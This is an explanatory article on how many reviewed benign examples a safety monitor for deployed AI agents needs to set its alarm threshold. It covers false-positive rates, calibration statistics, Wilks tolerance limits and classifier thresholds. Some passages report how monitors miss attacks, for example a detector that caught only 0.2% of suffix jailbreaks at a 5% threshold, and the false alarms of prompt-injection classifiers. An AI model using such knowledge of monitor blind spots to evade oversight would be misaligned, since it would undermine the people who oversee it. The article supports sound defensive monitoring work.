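# How many examples a safety monitor needs to define normal behavior

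## What a monitor learns from examples of normal behavior

Organizations that deploy AI models often run a monitor alongside them to catch misuse and misbehavior. The monitor scores the model's inputs, outputs or internal states and raises an alarm when the score is too high. It needs a standard of ordinary use to measure against, which usually comes from examples. Large developers have millions of examples, but a company that has just released an AI agent to its customers may have only a few dozen that anyone has checked.

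Suppose a firm's customer-service agent, built on a large language model, handles 2,000 conversations a day. Staff have read 40 of those conversations closely and judged them all benign. Before switching on a monitor that flags unusual conversations, the firm wants to know whether 40 examples are enough.

### From a conversation to an alarm

The firm first has to choose its alarm unit, the thing that the monitor flags or passes as a whole. This could be a single message, a conversation, or an agent's full run through a task. The firm picks the conversation. (Picking messages would turn 40 examples into several hundred, but they would come in clumps from the same 40 customers.)

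The monitor then gives each conversation an anomaly score, which rises as the conversation looks less like normal behavior or more like harmful behavior. Almost anything can supply this score. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) took it from Llama Guard, a ready-made safety classifier, which they ran after every turn to estimate the probability that the conversation was safe. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time that probability drops too low, so one bad turn is enough to flag the whole conversation. The deployer decides what happens after an alarm, such as stopping the reply or having a stronger checker or a person review the conversation.

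The monitor also needs a threshold, the score above which it raises an alarm. Scores have no natural unit, so a 0.7 from one detector isn't comparable to a 0.7 from another. Developers therefore usually score a calibration set, a group of examples already known to be benign, and choose a threshold that only a small share of them exceed. If the firm wants to flag 5% of benign conversations, it sorts its 40 scores and sets the threshold at the 38th lowest, which leaves two above it. The 38th lowest score is an order statistic, meaning the k-th smallest or largest value in a sample.

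### What the firm can measure

The 5% in that calculation is the target false-positive rate, the share of benign items the deployer intends to flag. With 2,000 conversations a day, nearly all of them benign, it amounts to about 100 false alarms daily. The realized false-positive rate is the share of benign items the threshold actually flags, and it can differ greatly from the target. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set thresholds for a 5% rate using 200 prompts from a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to prompts from real chatbot users. One detector's realized rate ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the language model it was attached to. At the firm's volume, that would mean 232 to 544 false alarms a day.

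The true-positive rate is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags. If the monitor flags seven of ten harmful conversations, the rate is 70%. Lowering the threshold never reduces the true-positive rate or the false-positive rate, so neither means much without the other.

Researchers often report a third quantity, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random benign one. As *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) explains, 1.0 is perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and the measure doesn't depend on a threshold. This makes AUROC convenient for comparing scoring rules but risky to rely on for anything else. Suppose there are 100 benign conversations, and every harmful one scores above 92 of them and below the other 8. The AUROC is 0.92, which looks excellent. But a threshold that flags 5% of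 the benign conversations is higher than every harmful conversation's score, so the true-positive rate is zero.

Tehabsim and colleagues tested detectors on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to produce what it would otherwise refuse. On Meta's Llama 3, one detector had an AUROC of 0.918 against a family of jailbreaks that append a suffix to a harmful request, but at a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, it caught 0.2% of these jailbreaks.

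All of these rates concern future traffic, but the firm has only past examples. The assumption that connects the two is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration and future items is equally likely, as when all of them come independently from one source. If the 40 calibration conversations and tomorrow's first benign one are exchangeable, and no scores tie, each of the 41 is equally likely to have the highest score. The chance that the new conversation scores above all 40 is therefore 1 in 41, or about 2.4%. This calculation doesn't depend on what the conversations are about or how the score works, but it does require the 40 to be a fair draw. If staff picked the tidy conversations that ended with a thank-you, the 1 in 41 figure is wrong.

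### Two jobs for one set of examples

So far the benign examples have only set the threshold. They can also do a second job, which is to shape the scoring rule itself. Examples that serve this purpose are reference data. Tehabsim and colleagues write the score as s(x; R), where x is the item and R the reference data. With C for the calibration set and α for the target false-positive rate, the threshold is then

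τ(R, C) = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores s(x; R) over all x in C.

Changing R changes the scores and therefore the threshold, while changing C changes only the threshold. Other reviews of the field also separate scoring from setting the threshold. *Critical Review for One-class Classification* (Hayashi, Cimr and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method as defining a score function and then setting a threshold, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) lists the choice of threshold as a separate challenge.

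The choice of reference examples can determine whether a monitor catches an attack, even when its false-alarm target stays the same. Tehabsim and colleagues tested a detector that compared each prompt with a bank of 800 benign and 800 malicious examples. They replaced 200 of the malicious examples with ones resembling the suffix jailbreaks, then reset the threshold for the same 5% false-alarm target. On Llama 3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. The swap involved malicious examples, so it does not measure the effect of adding benign ones.

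This is why no single number can tell a firm how many examples its monitor needs. To set a threshold, the firm has to locate one point in a list of scores. How hard that is depends on how far out the point lies and how sure the firm wants to be of it. Whether the agent answers questions about parcels or tax law doesn't matter here, because the calculation uses only the scores. But the number of examples needed for the scoring rule depends almost entirely on the subject matter, because the reference data have to cover the ways ordinary conversations differ from one another.

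The firm also can't safely use the same 40 conversations both to fit the rule and to set the threshold. A rule tends to give lower scores to the examples it was fitted to than to new ones. A threshold set on those examples is therefore too low, and the monitor flags more benign traffic than intended. The firm can avoid this by splitting the sample, but that leaves only, say, 20 conversations for each task.

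### Where the scoring rule comes from

A fixed guardrail classifier doesn't use the firm's 40 conversations to set its scoring rule, because a vendor has already trained it on labeled harmful and harmless text. The conversations are still useful for testing how the classifier behaves on local traffic, which may not be clear from its results elsewhere. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) examined classifiers that look for prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that an agent reads. One of them, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of benign web pages and 1.2% of benign emails, but 66.9% of benign software tool outputs in τ-bench, a test suite for agents.

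An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally as it processes and writes text. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained one on more than a million labeled pieces of agent activity, some harmful and some safe. They set its threshold separately, so that it flagged at most 5% of benign validation traces. At that threshold, it caught 93.1% of harmful pieces in held-out data. A deployer with 40 conversations could not repeat the training but could set a threshold in the same way.

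Both of these come from supervised classification, which learns from examples of each category. One-class detection, also called novelty detection, learns to recognize departures from normal using only normal examples. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a one-class detector based on distance. It turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and gives a high score to prompts that are far from their nearest neighbors in a collection of about 40,000 safe ones. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) presents another one-class detector that uses only 200 safe prompts.

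*One-Class Classification* (Khan and Madden, 2013) gives the example of a classifier trained to tell fruit from vegetables, which will label a cat as one or the other. A supervised monitor has the same problem when an attack resembles nothing in its training data. A one-class detector may give such an attack a high anomaly score.

With normal examples alone, a deployer can estimate how often the monitor rejects normal items but not how often it accepts abnormal ones, as Khan and Madden note. The firm's 40 benign conversations are therefore evidence about false alarms but not about misses. Monitors trained only on normal examples also usually detect less. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) compared one-class detectors with a supervised probe, using about 206,000 safe examples. On Llama 3, at a 5% false-positive rate, the probe caught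 90.5% of harmful items, while the best one-class detector for that model caught 45.7%. Their AUROCs were much closer, at 0.972 and 0.937.

The sample sizes reported in this literature understate how much data the detectors depend on. Hayashi and colleagues argue that a detector using features from a model pretrained on many categories has not really learned from one class, and they find that the top nine entries on a well-known one-class image benchmark all have this problem or a similar one. Nearly all detectors for language models also use pretrained features. Ganguly and colleagues, for instance, rely on three ready-made text encoders. So when a detector needs only 200 safe prompts, those prompts are the last and smallest part of the data used to build it.

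### Frequent, permitted, harmless

Asking for examples of normal behavior is also difficult because "normal" has at least three meanings: frequent, permitted and harmless. One-class detectors use the first. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality, and formalizes this as a point in a region of low probability. The paper allows that people can also decide what is normal, as they do with laws, which is the second meaning. The firm presumably cares most about whether behavior is harmless.

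Suppose that in four of an agent's 2,000 daily conversations, the executor of a dead customer's estate asks it to close the account and send the balance to a new name. Most samples of 40 conversations will not include one of these requests. The request is permitted and harmless, but it looks like theft because a stranger without the password is asking to move money. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of intrusion detection, observes more generally that false positives in production are rarely random and come from legitimate work that resembles an attack.

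A one-class detector cannot distinguish harmful behavior from behavior that is unusual but harmless. Ruff and colleagues illustrate this with a detector for which cats are normal. A dog is an anomaly and a LaPerm is only a rare breed of cat, but both fall in regions of low probability, and essentially the same methods detect both. Chen and colleagues observed the problem in practice when they tested one of their detectors on two kinds of benign material that were missing from its reference data. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe items, it flagged between 12% and 92% of the unfamiliar ones, depending on the language model. The flags on familiar items were also unevenly distributed. When they grouped the safe items for Llama 3 into clusters, the detector flagged nothing in 71 of the 98 clusters large enough to assess, but more than half of the items in 7 others.

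A habit can be common but harmful. Suppose that in 6 of the 40 reviewed conversations, the agent reads out the delivery address to someone just because they quoted an order number, and the staff passed all six because company policy doesn't cover it. A violent former partner could use this to find someone. A one-class detector fitted to these conversations will tend to treat the habit as normal. A supervised classifier trained to detect leaks of personal data might give the six the highest scores in the sample, but calibrating the threshold to a 5% target allows only two of the 40 to score above it, so at least four of the six leaks pass.

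In *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, Gates and Taylor (2006) dispute the assumption, which they trace to a 1987 paper by Dorothy Denning, that computer intrusions show up as abnormal use. They cite a day at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory when outsiders scanning the network made about 8 million connection attempts, more than double the number of successful incoming connections. Hostile traffic was therefore normal that day. Unusual traffic can also be harmless. They cite a study of strange traffic on a university department's network that found faults, a new protocol and a graduate student's project, but no attacks. They add that what counts as malicious depends on the site, since a military network may forbid the file sharing that a university tolerates. The proportions will be different in a customer-service channel, but low probability is still a clue to harm there, and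 the firm has to find out how good a clue it is.

### Why the question has no single answer

The number of examples the firm needs depends first on the rate it wants to promise. In a set of 40 conversations, a 5% rate amounts to two conversations, which the firm can at least count, while a 1% rate amounts to less than half a conversation.

The number of examples needed also depends on how confident the firm wants to be. Schirmer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of guarantee. An average guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets that might have been drawn, so a monitor calibrated on an unlucky set of 40 can do worse than promised even though the guarantee is true. A high-confidence guarantee holds for all but a small stated share of possible calibration sets, such as 5 in 100. It typically requires more examples, and the monitor detects somewhat less because its threshold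 has to be more cautious.

If the monitor must also learn the scoring rule from the examples, the number it needs also depends on how complex the behavior is. The normal behavior of an agent that only tracks parcels varies less than that of an agent that also handles refunds, complaints and bereavements.

Forty conversations drawn at random from last month's traffic give a monitor more information about normal behavior than forty from a single afternoon when the website was down and everyone asked the same thing. Statisticians describe this difference using the effective sample size, which is the number of independent examples that would carry as much information as the dependent ones. For the forty conversations from that afternoon, the effective sample size could be closer to one than to forty.

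## How far the real false-positive rate can stray from the target

Suppose the firm already has a scoring rule, perhaps a vendor's classifier, and uses all 40 reviewed conversations as a calibration set to choose the threshold. Assume for now that the 40 are independent draws from the same benign traffic the monitor will see. The firm can then work out how many false alarms to expect, and how far off that estimate might be, without knowing the distribution of the scores.

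### Where a new score can land

The simplest threshold is the highest score in the calibration set, so that the monitor flags any conversation that outscores all 40. The symmetry argument that gave a chance of 1 in 41 earlier works for any number of scores n:

P(a new benign item scores above the highest of n) = 1/(n + 1).

For the firm this is 2.4%, or about 49 false alarms a day, a rate nobody there chose. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) makes the point that when an intrusion detector uses the highest validation score as its threshold, the size of the validation set determines the false-alarm rate. A team that doubles its examples roughly halves its false alarms and may catch fewer attacks, without having decided to make that trade.

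The same argument covers lower thresholds. Sorted along a line, 40 scores leave 41 gaps, counting the open stretch at each end, and a new benign score is equally likely to fall in any of them. If the threshold is the l-th highest score, l of the gaps lie above it, so the chance of a false alarm is l/(n + 1). To keep that chance at or below a target α, the firm takes the largest l that fits:

l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋,

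where the brackets mean rounding down. For a 5% target, 41 × 0.05 = 2.05, so l is 2 and the threshold is the second-highest score. The average false-positive rate is then 2/41, or 4.9%, which comes to 98 false alarms a day.

In the earlier example, the obvious method put the threshold at the 38th-lowest score. That score is also the third highest, so three of the 41 gaps lie above it, and the false-positive rate averages 3/41, or 7.3%. The firm planned for 100 false alarms a day but gets an average of 146.

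*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of this slip in a system that checks AI-written literature reviews and flags citations that don't support the claims attached to them. The goal was to catch at least 90% of unsupported citations, so the paper calibrates on their scores and measures a catch rate instead of a false-positive rate, but the arithmetic of ranks is the same. With 25 calibration examples, the naive threshold caught 84.8% and the corrected one 92.2%, averaged over 1,000 random splits of the data. Counting gaps gives nearly the same rates, 22 of 26 (84.6%) for a threshold at the 22nd of the 25 scores and 24 of 26 (92.3%) for one at the 24th. With 200 examples, the two methods caught 89.6% and 90.1%, so the correction matters mainly for small samples.

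### The rate that one calibration set produces

These figures are averages over all the calibration sets the firm might have drawn. It drew only one, and the real false-positive rate of the threshold from that set could be well above or below the average.

We can work out how much the rate varies by replacing each conversation's score with the share of all benign traffic that scores higher. A conversation outscored by one in a thousand becomes 0.001, and the median conversation becomes 0.5. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1 however the scores are distributed, since 10% of conversations are always in the top 10%. Drawing 40 benign conversations is therefore like picking 40 random points between 0 and 1. If the threshold is the l-th highest score, its realized false-positive rate is the l-th smallest of those points.

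This quantity follows a known distribution. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give the result for outlier detectors and credit it to earlier work:

realized false-positive rate ~ Beta(l, n + 1 − l).

The Beta distribution describes quantities that lie between 0 and 1. Here its density at a rate x is proportional to x^(l−1) × (1 − x)^(n−l), because l − 1 of the points must fall below x and n − l above it. Its mean is l/(n + 1), which agrees with the gap argument. The chance that the realized rate exceeds x is the chance that at most l − 1 of the n points fall below x, which a spreadsheet's binomial function can compute.

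When the threshold is the highest score, l is 1 and the formula is short:

P(realized rate > x) = (1 − x)^n.

With n = 40, this probability drops to 5% at x = 7.2%. So the firm should expect 49 false alarms a day on average, but can only be 95% confident that the number won't exceed 144. It also has a 5% chance of getting fewer than three a day, which would mean the threshold was so high that the monitor also missed more harmful conversations.

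For its 5% target, the firm would use the second-highest score, a looser threshold. Nine out of ten calibration sets of this size would give a real false-positive rate between 0.9% and 11.3%, or 18 to 226 false alarms a day. The rate has a 40% chance of exceeding 5% and an 8% chance of exceeding 10%.

Moon and colleagues ran an experiment that tests the formula on real scores. The detectors they study turn a computer's activity into a graph whose nodes are processes, files and network connections, then score each node. One trained detector, with its threshold set to the highest score among 111,331 nodes from a validation day, raised 2 false alarms on test data with 281,585 nodes. They then recalculated the threshold from each of 100 random samples of 500 validation nodes, changing nothing else. The median was 464 false alarms, and the middle half of the samples gave between 203 and 869.

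The 1/(n + 1) rule predicts an average of 2.5 false alarms when the threshold is set from the full validation day and 562 when it is set from a sample of 500. For the small samples, the Beta law predicts a median of 390, with the middle half between 162 and 779. The observed numbers are a little higher, but chance could easily move the median that far in 100 draws. Moon and colleagues present this as an illustration using a single model. It doesn't measure how often such jumps occur in practice, but it shows that a detector can go from 2 false alarms to several hundred when only the number of examples used to set its threshold changes.

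### What the formula assumes

The Beta law requires continuous scores, which in practice means no ties. Many monitors break this condition. A language model that rates conversations from 1 to 10, for example, will give the same rating to many of them. If the monitor flags only scores strictly above the threshold, ties can only reduce the realized rate, so the upper limits still hold. If it also flags scores equal to the threshold, the limits can fail badly. Suppose the second-highest rating among the 40 is a 4, and a fifth of all benign conversations get a 4. A monitor that flags every 4 then has a false-positive rate of at least 20%. (A firm could draw such a sample, though it would be unusual.)

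The law also requires the examples to be independent, not just exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) explains that exchangeability is enough for a guarantee about the average over calibration sets. A guarantee about one particular calibration set also requires the sample's quantiles to converge to the true ones, which may not happen with exchangeable data.

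When examples aren't independent, the average false-positive rate can be right even though the Beta law doesn't describe the rates for individual calibration sets. For example, if we shuffle a closed archive of 41 conversations, calibrate on the first 40 and test the last, the chance that the last one scores highest is exactly 1 in 41. But the first 40 determine which conversation is left, so for any given calibration set the chance is either 0 or 1. In real traffic, examples can also be dependent in more ordinary ways, such as when several come from the same customer.

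### Why rare alarms need more examples

The standard deviation of the Beta distribution shows how the uncertainty shrinks as the sample grows. Write m for the average rate, l/(n + 1). The variance is m(1 − m)/(n + 2), and dividing its square root by m gives the relative spread:

√((1 − m) / (m(n + 2))) ≈ 1/√(nα).

The approximation holds when α is small but n is not. The product nα is roughly the number of calibration scores at or above the threshold. Those few scores determine the threshold, and the many ordinary conversations that score lower hardly help to set it. For the firm, nα is 2, so the relative spread is about 70%. The false-positive rate averages 4.9%, with a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points.

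Halving the relative spread takes four times as many examples. Keeping the relative spread the same while lowering the target from 5% to 1% takes five times as many.

The table applies the Beta law to a 5% target and 2,000 benign conversations a day. Each range covers the middle 90% of calibration sets, ranked by their real false-positive rate.

| Calibration examples | Threshold | Average rate | Range of realized rates | False alarms a day |
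|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2nd highest score | 4.9% | 0.9% to 11.3% | 18 to 226 |
| 100 | 5th highest | 5.0% | 2.0% to 8.9% | 40 to 178 |
| 200 | 10th highest | 5.0% | 2.7% to 7.7% | 55 to 154 |
| 1,000 | 50th highest | 5.0% | 3.9% to 6.2% | 78 to 124 |

The average barely changes from the first row to the last, so a firm that looked only at the average would miss the advantage of using 1,000 examples instead of 40.

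Bates and colleagues plot the same distribution for other sizes and targets. With 100 calibration points and a 10% target, they call the chance of a realized rate above 15% "non-negligible", and the formula gives 5.5%. With 1,600 points and the same target, they consider a rate above 12% very unlikely, and the formula gives about 0.5%. But they add that with 1,600 points and a 1% target, the realized rate can still exceed 1.5%. The formula gives a 3.3% chance of that. The chances of exceeding the 10% target by half with 100 points and the 1% target by half with 1,600 points are similar because nα is similar (10 and 16). Relative to the target, 1,600 examples give about the same precision for a 1% target as 160 do for a 10% target.

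The table's third row can be compared directly with a study of watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in a model's output that let a detector recognize the text. Text without a watermark corresponds to benign traffic. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision-Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (Samaraweera and Shekhar, 2026) used 200 of 1,000 unwatermarked responses to set a threshold for a 5% false-positive rate, measured the rate on the other 800, and repeated this with 20 random splits. The rate averaged 4.84%, but individual splits ranged from 2.38% to 8.62%, or from 19 to 69 of the 800 responses wrongly flagged.

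The measured false-positive rate had a standard deviation of 1.82 percentage points across the twenty splits. Under the Beta law, the true rate should have a standard deviation of 1.53 points with 200 calibration examples. Measuring a 5% rate on 800 responses adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.77 points, and the square root of the sum of the two squares is about 1.7 points. Twenty splits are too few to distinguish 1.7 from 1.82.

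Detection varied along with the false alarms. At the 5% target, the detector caught 77.8% of watermarked responses on average, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points across splits. In one calibration that Samaraweera and Shekhar report, the realized false-positive rates were all too high: 2.1% for a 1% target, 7.4% for 5% and 12.5% for 10%. Thresholds from one calibration set tend to err in the same direction because they rest on overlapping groups of high scores. A firm therefore can't check a suspicious threshold by computing another from the same examples. The relative error was largest at the 1% target, where the threshold rested on only about two scores.

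### What each guarantee promises

The firm with 40 conversations has a 40% chance that its realized false-positive rate is above 5%, even with a guarantee of 5% on average. Bates and colleagues imagine many practitioners, each with a different calibration set, some of them "unlucky". The guarantee is an average over the whole group, so any one practitioner can learn very little from it about their own system.

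If 1,000 firms each reviewed 40 benign conversations and used the highest score as the threshold, their actual false-positive rates would average 2.4%. About 630 firms would have a rate below that average, because a minority with high rates pulls it up. About 130 would have a rate above 5%, including about 50 above 7.2%. A firm couldn't tell from its 40 scores whether its rate was one of the high ones, and a high rate would persist for as long as the firm kept the same threshold.

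The average guarantee is useful to a vendor that calibrates a separate monitor for each of 500 customers and cares about the total number of false alarms, because false-positive rates above and below the target largely offset each other. It is less useful to a single firm, because the average is taken over hypothetical other firms and the firm's own rate may be above the target.

The same problem comes up in engineering, where data can be just as scarce. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) studies models that stand in for computationally demanding simulations, such as those predicting stress failures in an aircraft. Engineers want error bounds for each region of the aircraft, but some regions have very few data points. The standard guarantee still holds there, but results vary so much between calibration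 sets that the guarantee loses most of its practical meaning. The paper proposes a guarantee that makes a probability statement about the single predictor an engineer actually has, and shows that it converges to the standard one as the calibration set grows.

A deployer can use the Beta law to get a high-confidence guarantee by aiming for a stricter false-positive rate than the one it promises. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe how to choose the stricter target so that the realized rate exceeds the promised one in only a small share δ of calibration sets. The necessary margin between the two rates shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of calibration examples.

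Suppose the firm had 200 reviewed conversations and wanted to be 95% confident that the false-positive rate was no higher than 5%. The average guarantee would put the threshold at the 10th-highest score. Even with the 6th-highest score, the chance of a rate above 5% is 6.2%, slightly more than 95% confidence allows. The firm has to use the 5th-highest score, which lowers that chance to 2.6%. The average rate is then 2.5%, half of what the firm was willing to accept. With only 40 conversations, the firm can't reach 95% confidence, since even the highest score leaves a 12.9% chance of a rate above 5%.

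These calculations assume that the firm chose its target before looking at the scores. Staff may instead sort the scores, try a few thresholds and keep the one that seems to give a sensible number of alarms. The Beta law applies to a threshold whose rank the firm fixed in advance, and it can be too optimistic for one picked this way. Bates and colleagues derive limits that hold for every threshold at once, so staff can choose one after looking at the scores.

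The limit on the false-positive rate is looser if the firm can choose its threshold after seeing the calibration scores. With 1,000 calibration examples, a threshold at the 25th-highest score gives an average rate of 2.5%. If the firm fixed that rank in advance, it can be 90% confident that the real rate is below about 3.1%. If it wants to be free to choose any threshold, the limit rises to 3.8%. The difference is larger in a small sample. For a threshold at the highest of 40 scores, the 95% limit rises from 7.2% to 13.9% under one formula, or from 144 false alarms a day to 278.

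## The smallest sample that can support a promised false-positive rate

The firm needs at least 59 reviewed conversations to be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is at most 5%, even if it uses the highest score as the threshold, so its current 40 are too few. If it only wants a rate that averages 5% over all the calibration sets it might have drawn, 19 are enough. To estimate the rate to within half its value, it needs about 320. Two people who disagree about how many examples are enough may therefore be using different formulas.

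| Target false-positive rate | Average guarantee: 1/α − 1 | Guarantee at 95% confidence: log δ / log(1 − α) | Rate known to within half its value: 16/α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 320 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 1,600 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 16,000 |

α is the target rate, and δ is the chance of failure the firm will accept, which is 5% in the table. As before, the scoring rule is fixed, the benign examples are independent draws from the traffic the monitor will see, and no scores tie.

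### Where the three formulas come from

A threshold at the highest of n scores has an average false-positive rate of 1/(n + 1), and any lower score gives a higher average. The firm can therefore promise an average of α only if 1/(n + 1) ≤ α, or n ≥ 1/α − 1. For a 5% promise, 18 examples are too few, because even the highest score gives an average of 1/19, or 5.3%. With 19 examples, the highest score gives exactly 5%. This is a weak promise for a single firm, because a threshold from 19 examples has a 38% chance of a real rate above 5% and a 14% chance of one above 10%.

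For the high-confidence guarantee, the firm can start from the earlier result that a threshold at the highest score has a (1 − α)^n chance of a real rate above α. It needs this chance to be at most δ. Taking logarithms, and remembering that both are negative, gives

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

At 95% confidence, the minimum sample size is close to 3/α when α is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Raising the confidence level requires relatively few extra examples. At a 5% target, moving from 95% to 99% confidence raises the minimum from 59 to 90, while lowering the target to 1% at 95% confidence raises it to 299.

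This kind of guarantee sets only an upper limit on the false-positive rate. With 59 examples, nine out of ten calibration sets produce a real rate between 0.09% and 4.95%, or 2 to 99 false alarms a day. The upper limit may be all the firm cares about, but to plan how many reviewers to hire, or to compare two detectors that are supposed to raise the same number of false alarms, it also needs a lower limit.

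Under the Beta law, the standard deviation of the rate is about 1/√(nα) of its average. Roughly 95% of calibration sets give a rate within two standard deviations of the average, so to know the rate to within half its value the firm needs 2/√(nα) = 1/2, or n = 16/α. At a 5% target, the firm would set the threshold at the 16th-highest of 320 scores, and the exact Beta calculation gives about a 96% chance of a rate between 2.5% and 7.5%. For any other relative error r, the firm needs n = 4/(r²α), so knowing a 5% rate to within a fifth of its value takes 2,000 examples.

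The 16,000 conversations in the bottom row of the table equal eight days of the firm's entire traffic, and someone would have to check every one of them.

### From tolerance limits to classifiers

The high-confidence formula dates from 1941, when the statistician Samuel Wilks published an equation for what are now called tolerance limits. According to *Wilks Tolerance Limit Sample Sizes*, the equation gives the sample size at which, with a specified probability, the extremes of the sample enclose a desired proportion of any continuous population. A monitor's threshold is a one-sided tolerance limit on benign traffic, and the proportion of that traffic outside the limit is the false-positive rate.

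The distinction between the two guarantees is also old. Proschan compared intervals built from a sample's mean and standard deviation, and distinguished those that contain a proportion of the population "on the average" from those that contain at least that proportion in a stated share of repeated samples. Proschan also credits Wilks with a result for the average case.

Murphy's *Non-Parametric Tolerance Limits* (1948) includes graphs of the guaranteed coverage for samples of up to 500. The graphs are organized by the number of gaps between sorted values that the limits leave out, and the guarantee is the same whichever gaps these are. For example, covering 95% of a population with 95% confidence takes 93 examples whether the limits leave out one gap at each end, as Wilks's two-sided limits do, or the top two.

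Engineers use these numbers where each test takes substantial time or money. The National Academies' *Testing of Body Armor Materials* (2012) gives the same logarithmic formula for the smallest usable sample, and warns that the bound an analyst wants may not exist for the sample in hand. Nuclear engineers use the rule to decide how many times to run a reactor simulation with varied inputs, and Hallee and Metzroth (2017) call the 59-run version common in the industry. Hallee reports that the existing procedure for one reactor-safety code, which fits a bell curve to the outputs, required 1,200 runs, and that engineers developed a distribution-free replacement partly to justify fewer. The *method sampling wilks* manual page for Dakota, simulation software from Sandia National Laboratories, lists 59 as the default sample size.

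### The umbrella algorithm

Wilks's rule applies to a list of numbers, which a monitor usually has to learn how to produce first. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) showed how to apply the rule to almost any classifier. Neyman-Pearson classification is named after a classical approach to hypothesis testing that caps one kind of error and then minimizes the other. Tong and colleagues call their procedure an umbrella algorithm because it covers logistic regression, random forests, neural networks and anything else that outputs a score.

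For a monitor, the error rate being capped is the false-alarm rate. The algorithm takes a set of benign examples, a set of harmful examples, the limit α on that rate and the tolerance δ, and proceeds as follows.

1. Split the benign examples at random into two halves.
2. Train the classifier on one half together with all the harmful examples.
3. Score the other half, which the classifier has never seen, and sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
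4. For each rank k, compute the chance v(k) that a threshold at the k-th lowest score would have a real false-positive rate above α.
5. Choose the smallest k for which v(k) ≤ δ, and flag any new item that scores above that threshold.

An optional last step repeats the split several times and flags an item if at least half of the resulting classifiers flag it. Tong and colleagues prove the guarantee for a single split and rely on simulations to support it for the vote.

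The calculation in step 4 extends the (1 − α)^n formula for the highest score to every rank. The k-th lowest score is too low a threshold exactly when at least k of the n scores fall below the point that a share α of benign traffic exceeds. Each score does so independently with probability 1 − α, so

v(k) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n − j), summed over j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. When k = n, only one term remains, and it is (1 − α)^n again.

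Suppose a firm has 118 benign conversations and trains the classifier on half of them, leaving 59 to set the threshold. At a 5% limit, v(59) is 4.8% and v(58) is 19.9%, so only the highest score passes. With 117 conversations, one half would have only 58. Even the highest score in that half would fail, at 5.1%, so calibrating on it would produce no valid threshold. The minimum therefore rises from 59 to 118 when the same pool of benign examples also has to train the classifier. A firm that buys a trained classifier can use all its benign examples for the threshold, so it needs only 59.

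Tong and colleagues tested the alternative most people would try first. They generated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 scores each, with about half the scores from the class whose errors they wanted to limit. For each data set, they picked the lowest threshold that wrongly flagged no more than 5% of that class. Only about half of these thresholds had a true error rate below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the error over five portions of the data, did no better. This happens because both methods set the estimated rate at the limit itself, and an estimate that is right on average will be too low about half the time. The umbrella algorithm kept the true rate below 5% in at least 95% of the data sets.

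They also applied it to a case where nobody can collect more data. The Early Warning Project tries to predict which countries are at risk of state-led mass killing, and its records cover more than 50 years. Of 6,365 usable observations, 60 preceded the start of a mass killing. The error to cap here is a missed killing, so these 60 correspond to a monitor's benign conversations. Half of them, 30, are used to set the threshold. The formula gives 7.4% as the lowest miss rate anyone could promise from 30 examples at 90% confidence. Tong and colleagues suggest a limit of 20%, at which their best classifier would raise a false alarm in no more than about 40% of the other cases.

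Their advice to someone with too few examples is to accept a higher error limit or a higher chance of failure. (The preprint swaps two of the minimums it lists. The correct figures are 29 for a 10% limit at 95% confidence and 45 for a 5% limit at 90% confidence.)

### What each lower rank costs

At the minimum sample size, the threshold has to be the highest score, because v(k) rises as the threshold moves down the list and even the highest score only just meets the requirement. A single strange conversation among the 59, or a harmful one that staff mistook for benign, can therefore set the threshold, and the monitor then catches only attacks that score higher.

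To use the second-highest score at 95% confidence and a 5% limit, the firm needs 93 examples. The third-highest needs 124, the fourth 153 and the fifth 181. The first step down from the highest score adds 34 examples, and the next three add 31, 29 and 28. The increase per step eventually approaches 1/α, which is 20 here. At a 1% limit, the highest, second-highest and third-highest scores need 299, 473 and 628 examples.

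The extra examples lower the threshold, so the monitor catches more abnormal behavior. Hallee and Metzroth compared these limits with a standard normal distribution, whose true 95th percentile is 1.645. With 59 draws, the limit was 2.313, or 41% too high. It fell to 2.115 with 93 draws and the second rank, and to 2.034 with 124 draws and the third rank.

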